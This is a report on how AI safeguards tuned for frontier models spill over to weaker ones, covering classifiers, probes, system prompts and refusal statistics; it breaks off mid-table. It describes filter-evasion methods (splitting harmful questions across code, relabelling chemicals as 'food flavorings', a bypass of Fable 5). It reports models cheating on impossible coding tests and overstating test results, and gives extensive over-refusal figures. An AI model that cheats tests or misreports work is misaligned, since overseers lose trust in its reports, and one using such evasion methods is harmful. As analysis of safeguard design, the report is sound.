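# When Safeguards Built for the Most Capable AI Models Also Restrict Smaller Ones

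## How several models share one product

AI safeguards are measures that limit what an AI model will do for its users. A developer can train them into the model or build them around it as separate software. The large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each sell several models of different strength through the same chat apps and the same programming interface, or API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. Models that share a product may also share some of its safeguards. When a developer tightens a safeguard because people could misuse its strongest model, the change can therefore also apply to a weaker model that may pose less danger, an effect called spillover.

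Most of the restrictions at issue concern cybersecurity and biology. Much of the work in both fields is dual use. Defenders and attackers need the same knowledge of a software flaw, and the same laboratory methods can be used to develop medicines or weapons. A filter that stops attackers will also stop some defenders, and how many depends on how strict the developer makes it.

### The models on offer

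A company's models form tiers, from small and cheap to most capable. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting text, Sonnet 5.5 for a combination of speed and intelligence, Opus 5.5 for long coding and office tasks, and Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Fable and another product, Mythos, are the same underlying model. Trusted organisations that do dual-use work can get Mythos. The general public gets Fable, which has additional safeguards, so two products with the same abilities can have very different restrictions.

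OpenAI also has four tiers on general sale. Its developer catalogue, *Models*, lists GPT-6 Luna as the cheap model for "focused, high-volume tasks" and GPT-6.1 Terra as a fast one for images, computer use and writing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the two higher tiers, GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work and GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects. Both reached ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). In early December OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Cyber, a security model for eligible customers only, according to a Chinese news item, 格隆汇's *OpenAI正式推出新模型GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026).

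| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Haiku 5.5 (from $0.10 / $0.50) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 / $0.50) |
| | Sonnet 5.5 ($2 / $10) | GPT-6.1 Terra ($1 / $5) |
| | Opus 5.5 ($4 / $20) | GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 / $10) |
| Most capable on general sale | Fable 5.2 ($8 / $40) | GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) |
| Restricted access | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Cyber |

Prices are per million tokens (short pieces of text), with separate prices for input and output. Models in the same row are not necessarily equally capable. At both companies, the top generally available model costs up to eighty times as much as the cheapest.

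Google's two leading models are Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google released Argon to everyone on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Carbon, the stronger model, followed on 28 October, but at first only for selected cybersecurity defenders. According to Franzen, Google wanted to collect feedback and adjust the model's guardrails before a wider release (*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). Google made Carbon generally available thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

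Developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

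### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a small firm opens the Claude app, picks Opus 5.5 and pastes in a function that keeps crashing. She asks whether an attacker could exploit the crash and then asks for code that proves it.

The product first checks the user's account to see who has signed in, which plan they pay for and whether they have verified access, a programme that loosens some blocks for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. This step is usually the same for all models, since one sign-in covers them all, though the permissions attached to it can vary. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access for recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models since October 2026. It excludes the free plan. Each approval applies to one organisation's ID, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. If the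 programmer's employer has verified access but the programmer has signed in to a personal workspace, the blocks still apply.

Next the product places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the programmer's message. It may also add saved memories, attached files and search results. The system prompt is part of the product more than the model, so a company can use the same one for every model on the menu or write a different one for each.

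The text then goes through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores requests and can block them. On Opus 5.5 the classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A passage in an attached file can therefore cause a block even when the programmer's own words are harmless.

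One classifier can serve several models and still have a different setting for each. Anthropic states in *Refusals and fallback* that it sets safeguards "for each model individually and for each policy category", and its list of models with classifiers runs from Fable down to Haiku 5.5. Safeguards already differed between models in 2025, when Anthropic suggested that developers who met frequent refusals on Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions".

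Users are allowed to scan source code for flaws with Opus 5.5, but the classifiers may flag a request to generate an exploit. The programmer's question about the crash will probably pass. If the classifiers flag the request for proof, the app by default sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8, a step that developers call fallback.

If the request gets through, the model itself can still refuse it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training can also make them refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. This behavior depends on the model's own parameters, so it is the most model-specific part of the path. Still, one company's tiers may refuse similar requests because they are often trained in similar ways. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra", according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

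An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial answer when this happens. As with the input classifier, several models may use the same output classifier with different settings.

Another safeguard works after the programmer has closed the app. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retrospective analysis of misuse patterns among the company's defences. This analysis needs stored conversations, and the rules for storing them can depend on the model. Fable models, for example, require 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But when a developer suspends an account after such a review, the user normally loses access to every model in the product, not only the one that was misused.

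### Which part refused?

If the programmer never gets the exploit code, a separate classifier may have blocked it, or the model may have refused. When a classifier blocks a request, the model that the programmer chose may not have written anything. When the model refuses, it writes the refusal itself in ordinary sentences, sometimes with a reason or an offer of partial help.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, software that calls the API can tell a classifier block from a refusal by the model itself. *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. When a classifier steps in, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal"; when the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code; and when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as standard text. The company's earlier *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) also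 distinguished classifier blocks from model refusals, but gave "refusal" as the stop reason for both. Anyone who counts refusals has to know which description held for the model and month in question, because under the newer one a count of stop reasons misses every refusal that the model wrote itself.

A classifier's block normally also includes a category. Anthropic lists five: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and a catch-all for general harms. The category field can be empty, and Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent.

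People who use an app see less than this. The Claude apps show a notice when a conversation has moved to another model, and they label each answer with the model that produced it. But other companies that build products on the API write their own refusal messages, and a user who reads "I can't help with that" can't tell which part of the system was responsible. Anthropic acknowledges that its users experience some blocks "as a model refusing". Some of these blocks are deliberate, because the company sets its classifiers to stop some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

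Spillover is even harder to detect from outside. A user who knows that a cybersecurity classifier stopped a request still can't tell whether the developer chose the classifier's setting for the model in use or for a stronger one. A complaint that a small model has become stricter is therefore good evidence of a restriction, but showing spillover also requires some information about where the restriction came from.

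### Four forms of spillover

Spillover is a restriction that a developer chose for the risks of a more capable model but that takes effect on a less capable one. Strict safeguards on a less capable model are not spillover if that model's own abilities call for them. Spillover can happen in four ways: through a copied setting, a shared component, a flag that carries over between models, or a trial.

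With a copied setting, the developer deliberately gives a weaker model the limits it chose for a stronger one. Matching limits are weak evidence of copying unless one knows how capable the weaker model is. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5, but Anthropic gives Opus 5.5's own gains in ability over Opus 5 as the reason. If that is right, the restriction fits Opus 5.5 itself and is not a spillover from Fable 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks and left it with biology safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8.

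If two models run behind the same classifier with the same settings, or under the same system prompt, any change the developer makes for one also affects the other. A safeguard can therefore restrict the weaker model without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody may notice until users complain. Anthropic describes a single set of real-time cyber safeguards for its Opus and Sonnet classes. These block work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. This description is consistent with a shared component, but the same rules could also run on separate software with separate settings.

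Sometimes the restriction follows the user instead. A request to a strong model triggers a classifier, and the system keeps a record that affects what happens on another model. The API has a mild version of this for developers who have switched on fallback. Anthropic explains that once a conversation has moved to a weaker model, later requests go straight there for about an hour. This keeps the user away from the strong model without making the weak one any stricter. Full spillover would occur if a flag raised on the strong model also led the weak one to refuse. An old request that stays in the conversation could have that effect, because classifiers read the history along with the newest message. A mark against the account could also have it. Anthropic mentions "account trust signals" as part of its effort to refine the safeguards but does not list them.

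In a trial, the developer adds new safeguards to the weaker model early to learn how they perform before relying on them for a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. It automatically blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests, and a security blog's page on *Claude Opus* describes it as the first generally available model on which Anthropic tested the controls it needed before releasing Mythos-class abilities publicly. The developer intends this spillover, and part of the burden of preparing for the stronger model falls on the weaker model's users.

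The same restriction can thus be an oversight at one company and a deliberate policy at another. A gap between two models on general tests also doesn't settle whether the weaker one needs the restriction. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit a software flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, every one it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This could mean that the block on Fable 5 was stricter than it needed to be, or that Haiku 4.5 should have had one too. The remaining questions are whether restrictions meant for the most capable models really take effect on weaker ones and, where they do, whether that is a mistake.

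## Filters that run on more than one model

A classifier is probably the easiest safeguard to reuse. It is separate from the model it guards, so a developer that has built one for its strongest model can often use it with a weaker model without retraining either. How much of the classifier can be reused depends on its input. Some classifiers read the text of the conversation, while others, called probes, read activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

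### How to build a misuse classifier

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. In their example for chemical weapons, users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers considered the list of permitted topics essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

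The researchers then had a "helpful-only" language model, which is trained to assist but not to refuse, write questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a safeguard. They also had another model invent new attacks, and they added ordinary harmless material from contractors.

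They used these examples to train language models as the input and output classifiers. After every token of the answer, the output classifier updates its estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_t is the estimate after t tokens and τ is the cut-off, the system stops the answer at the first token where p_t > τ. One estimate above the cut-off is enough to stop the answer because the system can't take back text that the user has already seen.

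The last step is to choose τ. The researchers tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate. The procedure doesn't depend on how capable the guarded model is, unless the developer sets different limits for different models.

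The choice of rules and cut-offs strongly affects how often users' requests are refused. The researchers designed an early prototype to be as hard to break as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version refused about 1.74% with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With rules for chemical weapons only, refusals increased by 0.38 percentage points.

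### From the 2025 system to the 2026 one

The best-known figures for the first generation come from the chemical-weapons version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of a set of automated jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, but this is only a rough estimate because the researchers measured it on 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

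People also spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking the stricter prototype by hand. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme had found one.

In the first system, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer without seeing the request. Attackers could exploit this by scattering a harmful question across a piece of code, or by getting the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

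To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheap filter in front of the expensive one. In the final design, a probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe therefore usually adds some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal. OpenAI also has a two-stage filter for biology, although its first stage only checks whether the conversation is about biology.

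The researchers ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, as a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic without affecting the answers. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Their comparison of the four designs gives computing cost relative to the older pair of classifiers:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
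|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design with a tighter limit on false positives, it refused only 0.073%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the tighter limit and better training, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its clearest advantage is its low cost, which Anthropic estimates would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. A filter that raises costs by a quarter is hard to justify on a cheap model, so cheaper filters make it more practical for a company to use them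 on all its models.

### Text classifiers and probes

A text classifier needs only the conversation, so it can guard any model. In 2025, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a later study, Cunningham and colleagues tested the older pair of classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. They compared the results directly because they thought the system's strength depended mainly on the classifier and the change of model made little difference.

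A text classifier costs about the same per token whichever model it guards, which is a drawback for smaller models. A classifier the size of Haiku adds modestly to the cost of running a large model, but it could roughly double the cost of running Haiku.

Probes avoid most of this cost. A simple linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

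p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes h_t to write its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

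But a probe's weights fit only one model. Each weight applies to the activation at a particular position in a particular layer, and another model may have more layers or wider ones. Even when two models have the same shape, the activation at a given position can carry different information. So a developer has to fit a new probe for each model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long document dilutes a short harmful passage, so the researchers tried designs that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. They also combined the probe with a text classifier. The system allows requests that score below a lower cut-off, blocks those that score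 above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the text classifier. This combination made fewer errors than the text classifier alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, but the researchers warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Probes can also be more accurate than text classifiers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its model Beam with a text monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3. The researchers divided long sessions into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. However, the researchers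 allowed false alarms on up to 5% of the harmless sessions used to set the cut-off. These sessions were deliberately difficult, and 5% on ordinary traffic would be a hundred times the rate Anthropic measured for its 2026 system.

### What a second model can inherit

Each model needs its own probe, but a developer can reuse the training conversations because they are just text. Alfano and colleagues collected Beam's activations by running recorded conversations through it, including some that other models had written. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the same type of synthetic data to train probes and separate classifiers of several sizes. Claude 3.5 models had written the examples, and the classifiers were based on Claude 3 Sonnet models.

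A classifier's judgments can carry over as well. In one experiment in the 2026 study, the researchers trained a probe to match the scores of a large text classifier. If that classifier is too cautious about a topic such as toxins, the probe will probably learn the same caution.

| Part of the filter | What a developer must do to use it on another model |
|---|---|
| Written rules | Nothing |
| Training conversations | Nothing for a text classifier; for a probe, run them through the new model |
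| Text classifier | Nothing |
| Probe | Fit a new one |
| Cut-off | Nothing for a text classifier; for a probe, find a new value, perhaps with the same target for false positives |

Filters can share a target refusal rate even when their cut-offs have to differ. Cunningham and colleagues repeatedly set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whether the guarded model was Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 or Opus 4. This is sensible in research because it makes the designs comparable. A company that did the same in its products would give models of different strength equally strict filters without having decided that each model needed that strictness.

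Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes filter reuse in a real product. A probe screens all of the model's traffic for cybersecurity misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a text classifier. According to the card, the cyber classifier from Fable 5 "also applies" to Opus 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. A probe reads a model's activations, which differ between the two models, so Opus 5 almost certainly has its own. Anthropic probably reused the rules, much of the training data and perhaps the text classifier.

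This setting was copied, but it may not be spillover. In a test on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, and 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was clearly weaker than the model Anthropic designed the filter for but far stronger than its predecessor, and Anthropic gives that improvement as a reason for the stricter safeguards.

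Anthropic also reuses its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 has the same automated filters as Opus 5, and that Haiku 5.5 has the same safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The company treats all four models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon, even though Haiku 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the relevant tests. Capability thresholds like this one divide models into a few broad groups, so the weakest model in a group may get a filter that suits the strongest. Whether the filter is too strict for Haiku 5.5 depends on whether the model belongs in the group. Anthropic used only automated tests to decide this, with no human experts or trial participants, because the model was not at the frontier.

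### The safety margin

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it illustrated its deliberate safety margin with a diagram that arranges cybersecurity requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. In row A, which represents other models, the classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests and a band of probably benign ones next to them. In row B, which represents Fable 5, that band extends much further into the benign requests.

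Anthropic later described the types of work that each part of the diagram covers:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware, malware and tools for stealing data. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing (an authorised attack on a client's systems) and writing exploits. Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of it, but the safety margin covers a large fraction.
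- **Benign use** includes debugging, secure coding and installing patches. Blocks here are errors, and a wide margin makes them more common.

The margin catches more harmful requests and limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the filter, which unblocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

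The company widened the filter further after Amazon's researchers got past it. The new classifier blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's other filters could also be very strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in the model's first days, asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model.

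If a developer applied row B to a much weaker model, the same people would lose access to the same harmless help with debugging and security, because a text classifier scores a request the same way whichever model answers it. The benefit would be smaller, because the weaker model's answers are less useful to an attacker.

A filter built for Fable 5 could fit a weak model poorly. Anthropic's high-risk category for Fable 5 includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. A weak model can't find these either, so the classifier has nothing to block in this part of the category. But the classifier has to act before anyone knows what the model will find, so it would still stop a programmer who asks such a model to check her code, even though the model could only find flaws that other tools also find.

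Anthropic didn't apply row B to Opus 5 unchanged. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, while its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests and resisted an automated attacker about as well. This suggests that Fable 5's extra margin added little protection against the attacks in those tests, though it could still help against future jailbreaks. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

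### Why a small error rate can mean many blocks

Harmful requests are rare, so a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.38% of harmless requests may still block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

As an illustration, take one million requests, of which 20 are harmful. The 20 is an invented number, and the 0.38% is the 2025 figure, applied here to single requests although the researchers measured it on conversations. The filter blocks 0.38% of the 999,980 harmless requests, or about 3,800. Even if it catches every harmful request, it makes only 20 correct blocks:

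20 ÷ (20 + 3,800) ≈ 0.5%

So about one block in 190 is correct. At the 2026 rate of 0.05%, the same traffic would produce about 500 mistaken blocks, and one block in 26 would be correct.

Filters also block harmless requests from some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on questions about chemistry, the subject of that filter. If 10,000 of the million requests were about security and a security filter's 3,800 blocks all fell on those, it would stop 38% of them, and almost no one else would notice.

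A filter can be worth using even if few of its blocks are correct. If one of the 20 harmful requests could have led to a deadly attack, interrupting 3,800 harmless conversations might be justified. But if the developer puts the same filter on a weaker model with the same traffic, it still interrupts 3,800 harmless conversations, and each correct block prevents less harm, so the best cut-off may differ from model to model. Small models also tend to handle more requests. A company that uses a cheap model to extract data from ten million documents would get 5,000 blocks at a rate of 0.05%, and each could leave a gap in its results.

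### Filters that cloud platforms add

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud platform, which may add filters of its own. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one that looks for child sexual abuse material. This filter covers every Anthropic model on the platform, in all supported regions, and is separate from the filters Anthropic supplies with the models. It checks only the images in a request, not the model's answers.

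When the classifier blocks a request, the platform returns the web status code 200, which normally means success, along with a message that the content is prohibited. A customer's software that checks only for error codes could treat the block as an empty answer from the model.

The filter for uploaded abuse images is the same for the cheapest model and the most expensive one, but it isn't spillover, because the images are illegal and harmful whatever the model can do with them. The same argument wouldn't justify a uniform filter for exploit code, where the danger depends on how well the model can write it.

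## Standing instructions shared between models

A written instruction is even easier to share than a filter, because a developer can give every model in a product the same text with almost no effort. But the effect of an instruction can vary with the model that reads it, whereas a text classifier gives a request the same score whichever model will answer it. A developer who tests an instruction on one model may not notice how it affects another.

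### Where the extra text comes from

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example moves from the Claude app to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks it to fix her function. Claude Code first gives the model a system prompt that describes the job, the tools and the rules, then passes on her request. When the model calls a tool to open the file, Claude Code returns the contents, sometimes with a note attached. The model reads all of this as one long text, but the programmer normally sees only her message and the model's work.

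A product can also repeat instructions partway through a long conversation. By then the system prompt is many pages back, and the model may follow it less closely. If the product attaches a reminder to the user's latest message, the model reads it just before answering.

The extra instructions are in the product's system prompt, so the same model can behave differently in another product. Anthropic writes the system prompt for claude.ai. Developers who use the API write their own or leave it out, although Anthropic encourages them to use wording similar to its own wherever users could be in distress.

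Users can't tell from a refusal alone whether an instruction caused it. The best way to find out is to send the same request through the API with and without the instruction and compare the answers.

### Why one sentence can have different effects

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far, including its instructions, which it does not check separately. An instruction changes those probabilities by an amount that depends on the model's training.

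Part of the difference comes from how often each model refused before the warning was added. Suppose a warning doubles the odds that a model refuses a certain type of harmless request. A model that refused 1% of these requests would refuse about 2%, but a model that refused 20% would refuse about 33%.

Some models also respond more strongly than others to the same instruction, even when they misbehave at similar rates without it. *Claude Code*, a set of independent notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with coding problems that have no honest solution. Anthropic measured how often three models cheated with and without an instruction against it. The instruction reduced cheating from 37.5% to 20% for Mythos Preview, from 40% to 27.5% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 45% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. That is a reduction of almost half for Mythos Preview but only a sixth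 for Opus 4.6.

Developers sometimes write an instruction to correct one model's habits. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an independent analysis of Claude Code's source code, describes several such instructions for a model version codenamed Capybara v8. One told the model to write no code comments by default, because it wrote too many. A note beside it reminded engineers to remove or soften the instruction once a model no longer had the habit. If they forgot, a later model that wrote too few comments would get the same instruction.

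Another instruction told the model to report failed tests honestly, because 29–30% of its claims were false on some internal measure, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. It also told the model not to hedge results it had confirmed. According to the analysis, the engineers had found that a model told only to avoid false claims would add needless disclaimers. Both instructions appeared only in the version of Claude Code for Anthropic's staff. The code checked for the staff version, not for the model in use, so the instructions would probably still have applied if an employee switched models.

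### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic measured the effect of the claude.ai system prompt when it released Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Its researchers sent models single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Some requests were harmful, and the rest were harmless but about sensitive subjects. The researchers ran each set without a system prompt, as on the API, and again with the claude.ai prompt. The classifiers were off, so the results reflect only the models and the prompt.

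| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly, without → with prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% → 98.29% | 0.40% → 0.99% |

With the prompt, all four models handled harmful requests better but refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 changed the most in both respects, and its score on harmful requests rose from the lowest of the four to the highest. Anthropic attributes much of the low initial score to questions about illegal drugs, where the model's advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The prompt largely corrected this.

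The trade-off between fewer harmful answers and more mistaken refusals varied by model. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test, the prompt would prevent about 13 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and make it refuse 2 more harmless requests. For Sonnet 4.6, it would prevent about 6 harmful answers and cause 6 extra refusals. The two Sonnet models had the largest increases in mistaken refusals, even though they are less capable than the other two.

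This is not yet evidence of spillover. Anthropic describes the text as a "near-final version" of Sonnet 5's prompt, which leaves open whether the other models received the same text or their own versions. If they received their own versions, some of the differences between models may come from the wording rather than the models themselves. The test also compares a whole prompt with no prompt, so it can't show which sentences caused the extra refusals or which model Anthropic wrote them for. Fable 5 is harder to compare because its figures include only runs in which it reasoned before answering, while the other models' figures average runs with and without reasoning.

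In longer conversations, the prompt sometimes had opposite effects on different models. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 play a user trying to steer the conversation towards harm, and measured how often each model responded appropriately throughout. In conversations about child safety, the prompt raised the rate from 88% to 96% for both Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and from 89% to 96% for Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 92% to 85%. The margins of error are 3 and 4 percentage points, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall, but its reviewers noticed that the prompt sometimes made responses more permissive when a request was presented as fiction.

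The results for conversations about suicide and self-harm were more uniform. The prompt raised the rate of appropriate responses from 63% to 90% for Sonnet 5, from 58% to 96% for Fable 5, from 61% to 85% for Opus 4.8 and from 74% to 82% for Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error are as large as 14 points, but the first three models gained more than that. A developer who removed this prompt from a weaker model to make it less restrictive could therefore do considerable harm, since the danger in these conversations depends little on whether a model can write exploits or help design a weapon.

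Even when a prompt helps overall, one instruction in it can fail on a particular model. Both Sonnet 5 and the Fable 5 generation sometimes told users they had a condition they had never mentioned, usually depression. Anthropic found that changing the system prompt did less to correct this on Sonnet 5 than on the Fable 5 generation.

The prompt also affects behavior that has little to do with dangerous requests. It includes an instruction to treat political viewpoints even-handedly. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views in 45.7% of its answers through the API, where the prompt is absent, and 52.9% on claude.ai. For the newer Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 41.4% and 60.2%. A test through the API alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for people who use the app.

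### A length limit for Opus 4.7

The best-documented case of an instruction reaching models it wasn't written for involves code quality, not safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, added a line to the system prompt. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

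Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no problem and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Together with other changes to the prompt, it made the models' coding worse. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no figure for Sonnet 4.6 but lists it among the affected models.

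Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. But according to InfoQ (2026), a Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after the company announced the change.

The cause was hard to find because Anthropic had made two other mistakes in the preceding weeks. In early March it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Each problem affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Claude Code can also hand parts of a job to the cheaper Haiku model, and InfoQ reported complaints that it did this more often than users expected and that only detailed logs showed it. A user who has chosen Opus may therefore not know which model produced a bad result.

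Anthropic promises to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. It has also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, to ensure that changes meant for one model apply only to that model. It plans a more gradual rollout for any change that might reduce quality. These measures would also help catch a safety instruction that makes a weaker model refuse too much, but only if the tests include enough harmless requests. The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the first tests didn't measure what it damaged.

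### A warning about malicious files

Claude Code's malware warning is a safety instruction that Anthropic has used on models from Haiku to Opus. When the model opened a file, Claude Code attached a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious. In tests for the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 releases, Anthropic measured the combined effect of this reminder and Claude Code's system prompt, which contained additional instructions. The tests used 49 malicious requests and 61 harmless or dual-use ones, each run ten times. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 only in the earlier round and published the other four models' results with Opus 4.6.

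| Model | Malicious requests refused, without → with added text | Harmless and dual-use requests completed, without → with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% → 99.59% | 91.75% → 95.59% |
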